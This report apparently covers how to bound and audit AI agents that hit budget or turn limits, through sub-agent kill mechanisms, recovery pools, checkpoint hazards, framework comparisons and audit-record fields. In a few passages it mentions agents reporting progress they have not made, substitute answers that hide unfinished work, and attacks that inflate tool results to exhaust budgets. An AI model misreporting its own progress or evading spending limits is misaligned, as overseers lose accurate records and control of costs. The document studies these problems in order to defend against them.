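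Compensation cannot restore everything. For example, the warehouse may have put the item back on sale while the return was marked as accepted. *A Formal Approach to Recovery by Compensating Transactions* describes a method that leaves such dependent changes in place and guarantees only a consistent state, which may differ from the state that would have existed without the first action.

Microsoft's *Compensating Transaction Pattern* adds that the logic for undoing work is specific to each application, so an operator has to write a compensating action for each step. Because that action can also fail, it should be safe to repeat. During a bounded stop, it also needs a maximum number of attempts, and the clean-up list must include its cost and time. If the last attempt fails, the problem goes to a person.

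The orchestrator should establish what happened before it undoes anything, because compensating for an unknown outcome is particularly risky. Suppose it treats refund 131 as failed and reopens the return. If the original payment then goes through, the customer has both the money and an open return, and another agent may issue the refund again. arc42's *saga pattern* describes the same race, with a charge that goes through after its refund.

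The order of the steps can prevent some of this trouble. arc42 recommends making an irreversible action the pivot, the point after which the sequence only goes forward. For the refund agent, the pivot is the payment, so any step that might need undoing comes before it, and every later step must be safe to repeat until it succeeds. If the agent stops before paying, the clean-up reopens the return, but if it stops after paying, the clean-up sends the confirmation email, which the operator must count as a further external effect. The 130 earlier refunds were correct and need no compensation.

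### Reaching everything the run has started

Stopping calls to the model does not stop tool calls it has already requested. One reply can contain several tool calls, and an orchestrator that checks the budget only before model calls will carry out all of them. The blog post *The Budget Cap That Fires After the Action Already Shipped* argues that these are often cheap, irreversible actions, such as sending an email or confirming a booking. The post offers no data, but in such a loop the tool calls do run before the next budget check. If one reply had requested refunds 131, 132 and 133, the orchestrator would pay all three, and the stop could have four external effects instead of two. The orchestrator therefore has to check for a stop before each tool call as well.

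Sub-agents are easiest to stop if all their calls pass through one gateway, which can refuse new calls from every sub-agent at once. Sending each one a message is slower, and a sub-agent that has not yet received its message may start others. The gateway must refuse calls even from sub-agents that still have money their parent gave them. Otherwise, a sub-agent with $0.30 left could keep working after the trigger.

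The orchestrator may be unable to reach a sub-agent on another machine. To limit how long the sub-agent can continue alone, the orchestrator can give it permission to work for only 60 seconds at a time and keep renewing that permission. If the connection breaks, the sub-agent stops by itself when its permission runs out. It may send a last call just before then, so a stop could take up to 210 seconds: 60 of permission, 120 for the call and 30 for clean-up. The extra minute of work also needs a budget reservation, or spending could exceed the limit.

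Killing an agent leaves its queued jobs in place, and they are easy to overlook because they are not running processes. A worker program may pick one up an hour later and pay a refund for a run that everyone believes has ended. Each job should therefore include its run's ID, and the worker should confirm that the run is still open before starting the job. The check and the start must happen in a single step, as with reservations, or the run could close between them. A job that a worker has already started counts as in flight.

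On Linux, killing a program does not by itself kill the programs it launched. This is one way a command can continue after its timeout, as happened in Joshi's test. The orchestrator can prevent this by placing each command in a control group, a Linux feature that lets the system kill a process and all its descendants at once. *Agent libOS* likewise sets up containment for a process and its descendants before it runs agent-written code. Neither method can stop work on someone else's computer. Once the payment service has received refund 131, killing the process that sent it does not stop the refund and removes the chance of receiving an answer.

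### What breaks the bound

If a tool has no timeout, the orchestrator may wait for it indefinitely, so the stop can exceed its time limit. The orchestrator can impose its own timeout, but this limits only the wait and leaves the outcome unknown. Likewise, with refund 131, the stop ends within 150 seconds, but the payment may go through later. The limit of two external effects still holds because the operator counted that payment in advance.

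Some timeouts don't limit the total time a call can take. Some libraries restart the clock whenever data arrives, so a service that sends one character a minute never triggers a 120-second timeout. Others retry failed calls without reporting the retries to the orchestrator. Three hidden retries can extend a 120-second limit to 480 seconds and, without a key, result in as many as four refunds instead of one. In Li's trials, automatic retries like these reduced the share of tasks in which every action happened exactly once from 72% to 50%. An operator should turn off automatic retries or count every attempt toward the limits.

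The spending limit holds only if the reservation conditions described earlier are met and the clean-up list stays fixed. If the model can add checks to the list, the wind-down reserve no longer covers the worst case. Chen and colleagues also exclude from their guarantee orchestrators controlled by an attacker, calls that bypass the gateway, and side effects that nobody can observe.

The count of external effects includes only the direct effects of the agent's own calls. A refund may also cause the payment service to email the customer and the shop's accounting software to cancel loyalty points. An operator who knows about these indirect effects can add them to the count, but an orchestrator that handles only its own calls cannot discover them.

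The orchestrator can also crash during the stop, so a separate program has to watch the 150-second deadline and be able to withdraw the agent's access. When the orchestrator restarts, it must treat the outcome of every call it may have sent as unknown. *Agent libOS* records each intended call before sending it, so the restarted software can identify which calls to look up.

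## When may a stopped agent continue?

Once the refund agent has stopped, its operator has to decide whether it may finish the remaining refunds. If its cap is $10 and every restart brings a fresh $10, ten restarts could take the total to $110, and a fault that stops the agent each time could cause restarts all night. If a stopped run may never continue, the cap holds, but the work it was about to finish may be lost. The operator can avoid both problems by reserving part of the original budget before the run starts and letting only interrupted work use it. Chen and colleagues built their design around this idea.

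### A fixed plan with one grant for each subtask

In this design, the orchestrator divides the task into subtasks before the run and fixes which ones must come first. For a refund, these might be checking the return, paying the customer and sending the confirmation. Each subtask has its own list of permitted tools and a completion test that the agent cannot see. The agent may plan freely within a subtask but cannot add new subtasks, because each new one would give it another budget.

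To decide whether a subtask is complete, the orchestrator checks an outside record, such as the payment service's list of refunds. If the record confirms completion, the orchestrator issues a completion certificate, which unlocks the subtasks that depend on this one. Ordinary code does all of this without calling a model. Neither the agent's claim nor the word "completed" in a tool result counts as evidence. The certificate is valid only for that run and that plan. The orchestrator then replaces the subtask's conversation with a short list of facts, so later calls do not use tokens on the full conversation.

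The orchestrator gives each subtask a single budget, based on an estimate Ŷ near the top of the range that similar subtasks needed in normal runs. The budget is 1.02 × max(Ŷ, q₁), where q₁ is the most the subtask's first call can use. For example, if Ŷ is 40,000 tokens and q₁ is 25,000, the budget is 40,800 tokens. If that much is not available, the orchestrator suspends the work rather than grant a smaller budget.

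The published method for computing Ŷ does not seem to work for all of the paper's data. With the stated settings, it needs at least 19 training tasks, but one of the five task sets had only three. The method also counts a failed training task's resource use as infinite, so it gives no estimate for the banking tasks if more than one of the 58 training tasks failed. In the tests, agents completed at most half of the banking tasks. The training runs must have gone much better than the tests, or the researchers must have repeated the failed runs or departed from the method.

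### Frozen work and the recovery pool

The orchestrator freezes a subtask that runs out of budget, keeps repeating calls or errors without progress, or has a temporary failure such as a timeout. A frozen subtask gets no new ordinary work. A configuration fault, such as an unsupported model, ends the run immediately.

A frozen subtask can continue only by using tokens from a recovery pool, which in the experiments held 10% of the run's token cap. With a cap of one million tokens, ordinary work gets 900,000 and recovery gets 100,000. The run allows at most three recovery attempts, one at a time, however many subtasks freeze. Successful attempts count toward this limit, and all attempts must fit within the run's original deadline of 2,100 seconds. Nothing can refill the pool, so total use stays within one million tokens. If recovery drew on the ordinary budget, an attacker could cause interruptions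 to obtain more of it.

Before each retry, the orchestrator needs evidence of the failure from a source other than the agent. It must also settle outstanding token costs, establish the outcome of any external action it might repeat, and recheck the user's original permissions. If the same error keeps occurring, it needs new evidence that a retry could work. Once these conditions are met, it gives the agent a fresh context built from confirmed facts, without any results it has withheld as suspect.

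### How much work recovery saved

In the tests described earlier, Chen and colleagues ran the protected agent on 127 tasks from the public benchmark τ²-bench and compared it with a baseline that had the same plan but none of the controls. The results for their second model, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, resembled those for Qwen. Without an attack, the protected agent completed about 86% of tasks and the baseline 83%. When an attacker inserted 512 KiB of text into a tool result, the protected agent used about 186,000 tokens on average and the baseline 720,000. Protection saved far fewer tokens against the other two attacks, and at their highest intensities the protected agent completed fewer tasks than the baseline.

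The researchers also ran the protected Qwen agent with recovery switched off. These figures combine all intensities of each attack:

| Attack | Frozen subtasks that recovered | Share of recovery pool used | Tasks completed with recovery | Tasks completed without recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extra text that stays in the agent's history | 77% | 39% | 58% | 21% |
| One oversized tool result | 81% | 19% | 64% | 23% |
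| Repeated false timeouts | 59% | 32% | 55% | 31% |

Making every stop final would therefore have prevented more tasks from being completed than the attack did. With recovery off, the protected agent completed an average of 21% of tasks across all versions of the first attack, while the baseline agent still completed 57% under the heaviest version.

Recovery used few tokens. In the first row, it used 39% of a pool that holds 10% of the cap, or about 4% of the cap. This is an average over all runs, including any that never needed recovery, so some runs may have emptied the pool. With up to three injected texts, the protected Qwen agent did about as well as the baseline, but with four its success rate fell to 43%. The limit of three attempts may explain the drop, since a fourth interruption would have been final, but the experiment does not establish this.

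Chen and colleagues wanted to minimise false interruptions but do not report how often they occurred. When there was no attack, the protected agent did at least as well overall as the baseline with both models, which suggests that false interruptions rarely ruined a task. But a false interruption followed by a successful recovery would not lower the success rate, and it would still use one of the run's three attempts.

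The design also depends on trusted records and on tasks whose steps are known in advance and whose results can be checked. It suits refunds, because a database can confirm the result, but there is no such test for a research report. Under the threat model, an attacker can alter database records that the agent reads, but not the records that the orchestrator uses to verify completion. If both come from the same table, an attacker who changes it could also obtain a false certificate.

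### What a checkpoint can bring back

A checkpoint is saved state from which a run can continue. Restoring one returns the agent's records to an earlier moment but does not undo anything outside them, such as payments. If the checkpoint includes the spending counter, a restore can therefore let the agent exceed its cap. Suppose the orchestrator saves a checkpoint after the agent has spent $2 of a $5 budget, and the run stops at $5. Each restore resets the counter to $2 and lets the agent spend another $3. To prevent this, the counter has to be stored outside the checkpoint.

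A checkpoint can also contain permissions that someone has since withdrawn. *Agent libOS* gives a restored agent only the permissions that current settings still allow. It checks them again just before each action starts, because permissions can change between checks.

An external payment is harder to handle, because a model may not repeat its request exactly. *ACRFence* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) simulates an agent that transfers $500. The payee's receipt service then crashes the agent, and the software restores a checkpoint from just before the transfer. The agent sends the money again with a new reference number, so the bank treats it as a second transfer. This happened in all ten trials with a restore and in none of the ten without one. The simulation deliberately placed the checkpoint where a restore would cause trouble, so the trials show how the fault works but don't measure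 how common it is. An idempotency key would prevent the second transfer if the orchestrator kept it outside the checkpoint and reused it.

Restoring an agent can also make a used approval work again. In another of their tests, an employee obtained a manager's one-time approval to delete one customer's data, rewound the agent, and used the same approval to delete another customer's data. Both attempts succeeded when the server checked only that the approval was genuine. A server that kept a list of used approvals rejected every attempt.

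If the orchestrator makes a payment and crashes before saving its checkpoint, the restored agent may pay again. If it saves first and crashes before paying, the agent may skip the payment. *Safe to Resume?* (2026) concludes from such cases that the order of these steps alone cannot keep an agent's state consistent with the outside world. It also identifies 1,357 references in saved state whose meaning depends on outside conditions. For example, a note to pay "the latest invoice" may refer to a different invoice by the time the agent resumes.

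The software that resumes a run can introduce faults. *Resume Means Resume* (Khan, 2026), a separate paper from the catalogue of overruns, tested five agent libraries without using any models. LangGraph kept completed work when a run paused for input, but repeated recorded work after the operating system killed the process. CrewAI repeated completed work, contrary to its documentation. When several processes resumed at the same time from a single human approval, every process carried out the approved action in 36 of 40 test settings. An optional fix makes each process claim the approval in shared storage first, so one goes ahead and the rest are refused.

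### Checks before resuming

Suppose the refund agent stops on Friday evening and someone wants to resume it on Monday:

| What to check | Question for the refund agent | If the answer is bad or unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Permissions | May the agent still pay refunds for this person? | Keep the run stopped |
| The outside world | Did refund 131 go through, and has a clerk paid any others since? | Look up each payment before sending another |
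| Unsettled costs | Does the ledger include every call that was in flight on Friday? | Charge the full reservation for any call still missing |
| Cause of the stop | Did the money pay for refunds or for repeated errors? | Fix the fault before allowing more work |

The reason an agent reached its limit matters because more budget helps only if the agent can make progress with it. If the first $10 paid for 130 correct refunds, another dollar will probably pay for more. But if the payment service is rejecting every request, the agent will spend the extra money on requests that also fail. Retry loops are the largest group in Khan's catalogue of overruns, so an operator should not assume that a heavy workload used up the budget.

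### When a person extends the budget

A person can also raise the cap itself, which never happens in Chen and colleagues' design. With a cap H and at most m extensions of size e, the run can spend at most H + me. For example, a run with a $5 cap and two possible extensions of $2.50 can spend up to $10, and the operator knows this before the run starts.

Without a maximum number of extensions, the limit depends on the approver. Suppose a stuck agent starts with $5 and asks for another $5 each time it runs out, and the approver agrees 90% of the time. On average, the agent gets nine extensions and spends $50. Automatic top-ups remove the chance of a refusal, which is how Albergotti's $5 purchases added up to almost $500.

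The agent should never be able to grant its own extension. It is sensible to let the person who started the run approve the first extension and to require approval from whoever is responsible for the budget for the second. An extension should add money and nothing else. In *Agent libOS*, human approval cannot make up for a missing permission. Each approval should also work only once, or ten processes that resume from the same $5 approval could add $50.

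*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 203 users of coding agents, 39% of whom often reached a usage limit before finishing a task. Among respondents who had stepped in because an agent was using too much time or money, 63% wanted the agent to check in when usage exceeded expectations, compared with 20% of other respondents.

People who are asked to approve an action may not look closely at it. In the same survey, 64% often approved at least one type of action without close review. Even among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, the figure was 61%. Respondents reported their own habits, and the sample was not representative. But *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026), which draws on 18 interviews and a survey of 115 practitioners, also warns that repeated approval may reflect fatigue rather than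 a settled preference. Some users stop answering prompts and set the agent to approve actions automatically. Such actions were involved in 80 of the 290 reports of file damage that *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined.

The most direct evidence comes from *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026). In this experiment, 113 people who do not work in software supervised a simulated assistant through 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the assigned task. People who had to approve every action allowed 40.3% of the actions that went beyond the task. About a third of them approved a $25 airport lounge pass that the task did not call for. The money was not real, which may have made them less careful.

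Fatigue from too many prompts does not fully explain these approvals. A second group saw only ten prompts, because a model had already allowed the other actions, and approved 46.1% of the seven. A third group set its own rules in advance, saw about 11 prompts on average, and approved 66.8% of the out-of-task actions that the rules referred back to it. This group is harder to compare because its rules determined which actions it saw. Asking less often may save time, but this experiment gives no reason to expect better decisions.

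These studies all concern permission to act, not requests for more budget. A budget request may be easier to judge than a computer command, because the main question is whether the remaining work is worth a stated sum. The approver still needs enough information to answer it. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) notes that a bare "Allow this action?" leaves people guessing, and "Add $5?" has the same fault. A useful request for the refund agent would give the amount spent, the number of refunds the payment service confirms, any payment still in doubt, the reason for the stop, and the most the extension could cost. The orchestrator should supply these details from its own records, because a stuck agent may report progress it has not made.

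If approvers grant nearly every request, the operator should plan for spending of H + me and decide whether that amount is affordable.

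## What do current agent frameworks do at their limits?

Before granting an extension, the approver needs to know what the stopped run spent, what it finished and why it stopped. How easily the operator can find this out depends on the agent framework, the library that runs the agent's loop. By default, three widely used frameworks (Anthropic's Claude Agent SDK, the OpenAI Agents SDK and LangGraph) give a clear signal when a run reaches a limit. But OpenAI's SDK and LangGraph let developers replace that signal with what looks like an ordinary result.

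### Three frameworks compared

Anthropic's *How the agent loop works* describes a cap on turns and a cap on dollars. OpenAI's *Running agents* (February 2026 version) describes a cap on turns. LangChain's *GraphRecursionError* describes the exception that LangGraph raises when a run has used all its steps. An exception is an error that interrupts the calling program unless the program has code to catch it.

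| | Claude Agent SDK | OpenAI Agents SDK | LangGraph |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the operator can limit | Turns that use a tool; dollars | Turns | Steps |
| Default | No limit on either | A set number of turns | A set number of steps |
| When the limit takes effect | Turns: before the next tool-use turn. Dollars: once spending reaches the cap | Before the next model call, after the last tools have run | When no steps remain |
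| What the caller receives | An error status and no answer; a single-shot call then also raises an exception | An exception, or a substitute answer if the developer has written a handler | An exception, unless the graph ends itself first |
| Whether partial work survives | Yes, in a session the caller can resume | Yes, attached to the exception | Only if the developer saves checkpoints or returns the state early |
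| What the caller can record | Cost, tokens, number of turns, session ID | New messages, raw model replies, last active agent | The exception and any saved state |
| Relevant versions | Claude Code 2.1.217 or later, for stopping sub-agents at the dollar cap | 0.8.0 (5 February 2026) for handlers; 0.16.0 (7 May 2026) for switching the limit off | 0.1 for the exception; 0.2 for the count of remaining steps |

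The same numerical limit means different things in different frameworks. Suppose the invoice agent makes ten lookups, one at a time, and then answers. Anthropic's SDK counts ten turns, because the final answer uses no tool. OpenAI's counts eleven, one for each call to the model. In LangGraph's usual arrangement, the model call and the tool call are separate steps, so the same run takes 21 steps.

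Neither kind of default is safe for every operator. An agent with no limit can keep spending until it ends the task itself, while a default limit may cause legitimate work to fail. LangChain warns that complex graphs may reach its default limit naturally, and Khan records that an example in the documentation of another framework, Pydantic AI, failed because it hit the default token limit.

Developers may respond by raising the limit so high that it no longer protects them. LangChain's troubleshooting advice shows how to set it to 1,000 steps, which allows about 500 model calls. If an agent starts with 2,000 tokens and adds 1,500 per call, and the orchestrator doesn't condense the text, the input for 500 calls would cost about $940 at Claude Opus 5's uncached price, or just under $100 with a perfect cache.

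### A status without an answer

The Claude Agent SDK ends each run with a result message. Its status is "success", "error_max_turns", "error_max_budget_usd" or one of two other errors. The answer field exists only on success, so a program cannot mistake a half-finished answer for a complete one. Every result message includes the cost, the number of turns and a session ID that the caller can use to resume the run.

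A single-shot call first delivers this message and then raises an exception. A program that catches only the exception gets text such as "Reached maximum number of turns" and may lose the cost and session ID. A streaming session, in which the program can keep sending messages, stays open after a limit error.

Some of the message's fields are easy to misread. The "stop_reason" field gives the reason the model stopped writing its last reply, not the reason the run ended. After a limit error, Anthropic fills it from the last reply before the limit, so an audit record that copied only this field would omit the breach. The "usage" field leaves out sub-agents' tokens, which appear in a separate field. After a crash, the cost fields may be zero even though the run has spent money.

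Anthropic describes the dollar cap as taking effect once spending reaches it, so the last call can probably exceed the cap, as with the other cost checks described earlier. Sub-agents' spending counts toward the total. When the total reaches the cap, the SDK blocks new sub-agents and stops those still running in the background. This requires Claude Code 2.1.217 or later.

If a message is waiting in a streaming session when the agent reaches its turn cap, the SDK begins a new turn for that message and restarts the count from zero. With a cap of 30 and nine waiting messages, the session could take up to 300 tool-use turns. An operator who wants to limit the whole session has to keep a separate count.

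### One breach, two designs

OpenAI's SDK can respond to the same breach by either raising an error or returning a substitute answer. Suppose the invoice agent has 100 invoices to check, looks up one per turn and has a limit of 60 turns. In its sixtieth reply, the model requests invoice 60. The SDK looks it up, returns to the start of the loop and finds that another turn would exceed the limit. The SDK now has the data for invoice 60, but the model has not read it.

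By default, the SDK raises an exception called "MaxTurnsExceeded". The calling program can tell from the name alone that the run did not finish and which limit stopped it. A 2025 version of OpenAI's reference also lists a "run_data" field on the exception, which can hold the original input, the new messages, the raw model replies and the last active agent. Ordinary code could use these to list the 60 lookups and find that the model never responded to the last one. The field starts out empty, so the program has to check that it contains data.

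Developers can easily miss this data. In a post on OpenAI's forum, *MaxTurnsExceeded error during agent tool execution*, a user reports that they couldn't retrieve the final output or the last tool result, although some work seemed complete. The user caught the exception and tried one more round, which raised the same exception. The missing results may have been attached to the exception.

The exception does not show why the agent used so many turns. Sixty useful lookups and sixty repetitions of one failed lookup produce the same error, so the program has to examine the messages before anyone decides whether to allow more turns.

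The second design uses a handler, a function the developer writes for the SDK to call at the turn limit. In OpenAI's example, the handler returns "I couldn't finish within the turn limit. Please narrow the request." The calling program receives this text as the run's final output, where a real answer would be. A person would understand the message, but a program that stores any text it receives and marks the batch as checked would release the other 40 invoices for payment. If the handler returned "No discrepancies found so far", even a person might miss the problem.

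The handler's author can prevent this by returning a status and a list of unchecked invoices in separate fields, which the program reads before using the text. MANTA's typed stop reason, described earlier, serves the same purpose.

The developer must also choose whether to include the substitute answer in the conversation history. OpenAI's example leaves it out, so if the user asks a follow-up question, the model may have no record that the earlier attempt stopped early. If the developer includes it, the history contains a reply the model did not write. Either choice can mislead someone who sees only the conversation, so the stop reason needs a separate record.

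Substitute answers are riskier when the caller is another agent. In the Claude Agent SDK, a parent agent receives only a sub-agent's final response, not the steps that led to it. In any framework that works this way, the parent can't tell that a sub-agent checked only 60 of 100 invoices unless the response includes that fact. What the parent receives therefore has to include the sub-agent's stop reason.

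### Ending before the limit

LangGraph lets the agent's own program avoid the exception. LangChain's *How to return state before hitting recursion limit*, a 2025 guide, adds a value that counts the steps left. The developer's code checks this value and, when it gets low, ends the run and returns the results so far. LangChain's 2026 reference still lists the feature under *RemainingSteps*.

This works like a soft limit with a closing turn. If the invoice agent leaves its loop with three steps remaining, it can use them to list the unchecked invoices. The caller gets all the finished work without recovering it from an exception. But because the run never reaches its hard limit, it ends without an error. Unless the developer adds a field for the stop reason, the caller cannot distinguish an agent that ran short of steps from one that finished its task.

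An exception or an error status is the safer default for a program that runs unattended, because a developer who forgets to handle it gets a visible failure. A substitute answer suits a chat service, where a person reads the reply and can ask again. Both kinds of response need to include a machine-readable reason.

### Have the gaps in Khan's catalogue closed?

Khan's catalogue includes an entry on what the OpenAI Agents SDK does when an agent exceeds its turn limit. Asked about a graceful way to end such a run, a maintainer replied, "We don't have anything amazing here right now." OpenAI then added handlers for this case in version 0.8.0, dated 5 February 2026 (OpenAI, 2026), so the gap had narrowed four months before Khan's paper appeared.

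The gap has not closed completely, because developers have to write the handler themselves, and in the February guide handlers covered only the turn limit. In version 0.16.0, OpenAI also let developers switch off the turn limit but kept the existing default. Switching it off is useful for a long run with a budget set at a gateway, but without that budget the run may have no limit.

The catalogue also includes the $235 condensing loop in Claude Code. By December 2025, Anthropic had added the dollar cap to the Python version of its SDK, which passes it on to Claude Code. A $20 cap would have stopped a run with this fault much earlier. But the SDK sets no cap by default, so a developer who doesn't set one has no more protection than before.

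### Gateways and payment services

An operator can also set a budget at a gateway. LiteLLM, which Khan tested, lets operators attach budgets to the keys that programs use to reach a model. These budgets cover agents built with different frameworks, and an agent cannot remove its budget by changing its own program if it has no other route to the model. A single call can still exceed the budget, as happened in Khan's tests.

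A gateway has less information about the task than the framework does. When the gateway rejects a call, the framework may record only that a model call failed. The Claude Agent SDK gives failed provider calls and cancelled requests the same status, "error_during_execution". It would probably also give that status to a spent gateway budget, as it does to outages that a retry might fix.

Payment services can give a clearer signal. Khan describes ATXP, a service that gives an agent a wallet and returns the HTTP status code 402, "Payment Required", when the wallet is empty. An orchestrator can treat that code as final and retry only after overloads and rate limits. Khan classes this as a late check because the agent has already sent its request, but the agent should not incur a model charge if the service refuses the request before forwarding it to the model.

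If an operator sets caps at several layers, the framework's cap should be the lowest, so that most breaches end with the framework's more detailed status. With a framework cap of $4 and a gateway cap of $5, the gateway would act only if the framework failed to stop the run or a single call cost more than the remaining dollar.

### Provider caps and late bills

Khan recommends a provider's own cap when an operator uses only one provider, because client software cannot bypass it. Such a cap applies to an account, a workspace or a session, so it may not divide the money among agents that share the same one, and it cannot limit spending with another provider. In one passage, Khan lists OpenAI's "max_completion_tokens" among the caps on cumulative spending, but it limits only a single call.

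To enforce a cap or send an alert, the provider also needs to know what the customer has spent. AWS's *Agent cost governance and continuous optimization* contrasts detecting a runaway agent within minutes with finding it days later in billing data. If the figures are two days old, an agent spending $10 an hour can spend another $480 before the cap or alert triggers. A cap based on live usage would avoid this delay, so operators should find out which figures a particular cap uses.

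AWS ranks companies' cost controls on a five-level maturity scale. Account-wide budgets with basic alerts reach only level two. Level three requires automatic limits per cycle (one pass of the loop), per task and per day.

### AWS's three ceilings

The ceilings catch different problems. Suppose, for illustration, that an operator allows 50 cents per cycle, $5 per task and $200 per day. AWS doesn't suggest any amounts.

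- A single cycle that would process a huge file for $2 breaks the first limit.
- A task with 30 cycles at 20 cents each would cost $6. No cycle breaks the first limit, but the task breaks the second.
- Sixty tasks at $4 each would cost $240. Every task is within its own limit, but together they break the third.

AWS advises operators to check these limits before each call, at a gateway outside the agent's loop, so that nobody can persuade the agent to ignore them. The advice does not cover how the gateway should estimate a call's cost in advance. Without a reservation, the $2 cycle would go ahead.

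AWS also recommends throttling, or slowing an agent down as its daily budget runs low. This is for sustained heavy use, whereas cut-offs are for individual runaway sessions. Throttling gives staff more time to react and keeps the agent working, but it does not reduce the number of calls a task needs.

Throttling can even make each call more expensive. If calls are more than five minutes apart, the cached text expires between them, as in the earlier example of a slow tool. An operator who throttles agents should therefore keep calls less than five minutes apart or pause the run completely. AWS's guidance promotes its own products and reports no tests of these controls, so it is better evidence of what operators can set up than of how well the controls work.

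### Limits in evaluations

Researchers who test agents also have to decide how to count a run that ends early. If 60 of 100 runs succeed, 25 finish with a wrong answer and 15 run out of budget, the success rate is 60% of all runs or 71% of those that finished. The first figure measures how often the agent succeeds within that budget, and the second leaves out the runs that exhausted it. A reader needs the count for each outcome to compare the result with a test that used a different budget.

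*Async-RBench* (Zeng, Ou and colleagues, 2026) separates task success from how well the agent handled one event during the task. The benchmark has 200 tasks in which a main agent keeps working while sub-agents send results. In each task, one result requires a particular response, such as revising earlier work or ignoring an outdated report. Half the response score depends on what the agent did and half on the outcome. In one run, GPT-5.6 Terra met two of three requirements for its actions and achieved the right outcome, so it scored (2/3 + 1)/2, or 83.3 out of 100.

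The main agent scores zero if it ends the run before the chosen result arrives. It also scores zero if it receives the result and does everything wrong. The score alone therefore cannot distinguish stopping too soon from responding badly, but researchers can tell them apart because the benchmark also logs whether the result reached the agent. In some of the runs the researchers examined, the main agent stopped before it had included material that the task required.

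The benchmark's software holds each result back until the task reaches a suitable point, but it has its own time limit so that a run cannot wait forever. When it releases a result because the time has run out, it logs that too, so anyone who later questions a score can check whether the limit affected the run.

The results are also relevant to sub-agents that reach their budget. In tasks where a sub-agent failed, nine agents averaged a response score of only 12.2 out of 100, the second lowest of eight scenarios. In one of these tasks, a sub-agent declines its part of a delivery order, and the main agent has to reassign that part while keeping the valid routes. Running out of budget is a different kind of failure, but it leaves the main agent with a similar job. The sub-agent therefore needs to return a clear error, but an operator should not assume that the main agent will respond to it well.

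## What must the audit record of a limit breach contain?

An exception or error status lets the calling program react to a stop, but it is often gone by the time anyone investigates. The audit record therefore has to answer six questions for an outsider who may arrive months later:

| Question | Fields that answer it |
|---|---|
| Which limit stopped which run? | Run, agent and parent agent; name and value of the limit; trigger time |
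| Who set the limit? | Version of the policy that contains it; person who approved that version; person responsible for the run |
| What did the orchestrator measure, and how? | Use at the trigger; source of each figure |
| What did the system do? | Stop reason; resulting state |
| What did the run leave unfinished? | Task result; calls in flight and their outcomes; unsettled cost |
| Who allowed it to continue? | Any later extension, with its size, time and approver |

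The record should identify the parent agent because a sub-agent can use up its own share while its parent still has money. It should also give the source of each figure because a provider can under-report use, as in Khan's simulation. An investigator who knows that a figure came from usage reports can compare it with the bill.

### What a general standard covers

AU-3, a control in the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) security catalogue SP 800-53, specifies the content of audit records. Tarleton State University's *AU-3*, a page in the university's list of controls, reproduces the six things a record must establish: the type of event, when it occurred, where it occurred, its source, its outcome, and the identity of anyone or anything associated with it.

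An operator could satisfy AU-3 with this entry: "Run stopped; 2 October 2026, 17:42:14; server 2; orchestrator; success; refund agent." "Success" means the stop worked. The entry identifies the agent and the time, but not the limit, the amount spent or the payment still in doubt.

Some of the missing fields fit under AU-3's headings. STIGViewer's *Content of Audit Records* says in its discussion of the control that the outcome can include the system's security and privacy posture after the event, so the resulting state could go under that heading. "Identity" is broad enough to include a parent agent and an approver. But none of the six items calls for a threshold, a measured value or the version of a rule. The discussion also mentions "success or fail indications", but neither describes a payment with an unknown outcome.

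NIST wrote AU-3 for computer systems in general, so these gaps are not surprising. An operator could add the fields for agents through AU-3(1), an optional addition to the control that lets an organisation require further content.

OWASP's *Input threats* is closer to what an agent needs. It recommends ending a run cleanly at a hard limit "with audit and alert". It suggests that the log include the agent's identity, the policy decision with a short rationale, the outcome, identifiers that link agents and sessions, and the session's cumulative resource use. An operator would still need to add the limit's value and the unsettled cost.

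### A record of the refund agent's stop

The refund agent stopped because its next call could have taken spending past the $9.50 available for ordinary work. Refund 131 was in flight at the time, and its outcome stayed unknown. With invented names and times, the orchestrator could record the stop like this:

```
 1  event        run_stopped, 2026-10-02 17:42:14, orchestrator, server 2
 2  identity     run refunds-0412, refund-agent 3.1, parent none
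 3  responsible  returns-lead
 4  limit        run_cost: cap $10.00, wind-down reserve $0.50
 5  policy       refund-limits version 12, approved by finance-lead
 6  use          settled $8.90, in flight $0.60, next call $0.20
 7  source       settled: provider usage reports; others: maximum estimates
 8  trigger      2026-10-02 17:40:00
 9  stop_reason  next_call_over_limit
10  task_result  incomplete: 130 refunds confirmed by payment service
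11  open_calls   refund-131: sent 17:39:48, key 7f3a, outcome unknown
12  final_cost   settled $9.41, unsettled at most $0.02
13  state        stopped, no new calls accepted, refunds clerk informed
```

- Line 1 contains the event, its time, its source and its location, as AU-3 requires.
- Line 2 includes the version of the agent's software, in case a later version behaves differently. No other agent started this one.
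- Line 3 gives a role, which protects the employee's privacy. The operator has to keep a dated list of who held each role.
- Line 4 includes the wind-down reserve because ordinary work ends at $9.50, not at $10.00.
- Line 5 lets an investigator retrieve the full rules in force on that Friday, including the clean-up list and the choice to stop at the first refusal, even if someone has changed them since.
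- Line 6 contains the three amounts behind the refusal, which add up to $9.70.
- Line 7 separates the measured figure from the two estimates.
- Line 8, together with line 1, shows that the stop took 134 seconds. The operator had allowed 150.
- Line 9 distinguishes a refused call from an actual overshoot, which would need a different code.
- Line 10 relies on the payment service's list of refunds and not on the agent's own account.
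- Line 11 includes the idempotency key, so that anyone who repeats the request can use the same one.
- Line 12 covers the agent's running costs, not the money refunded to customers. The other calls in flight and the clean-up added 51 cents after the trigger.
- Line 13 gives the state in which the orchestrator left the run and the person who now has to act.

An audit record is easier to search if it stores information in separate fields rather than in sentences. In *Agent Flight Recorder*, Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026) planted failures in synthetic agent logs and searched for the safety check that had evaluated a destructive command. A text search of plain logs returned 79 matches, only one of them relevant, while a search on a named field returned only the relevant one. The researchers wrote both the failures and the queries, and an operator with a mature logging system would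 probably already have something better than plain text search.

### The same record with two lines missing

Without line 6, the run would seem to have stopped for no reason, because its final cost of $9.41 is below both the cap and the $9.50 available for ordinary work. An investigator could not tell whether the orchestrator had correctly refused a call or malfunctioned, or how large any refused call was.

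Without line 11, the record would not show that refund 131 is in doubt. Line 12 would still show that up to two cents are unsettled, but not for which call. Since line 10 shows 130 confirmed refunds, someone resuming the run on Monday would naturally start with refund 131 and might pay it a second time. A record without lines 11 and 12 would still satisfy AU-3.

### Intent first, then outcome, then settlement

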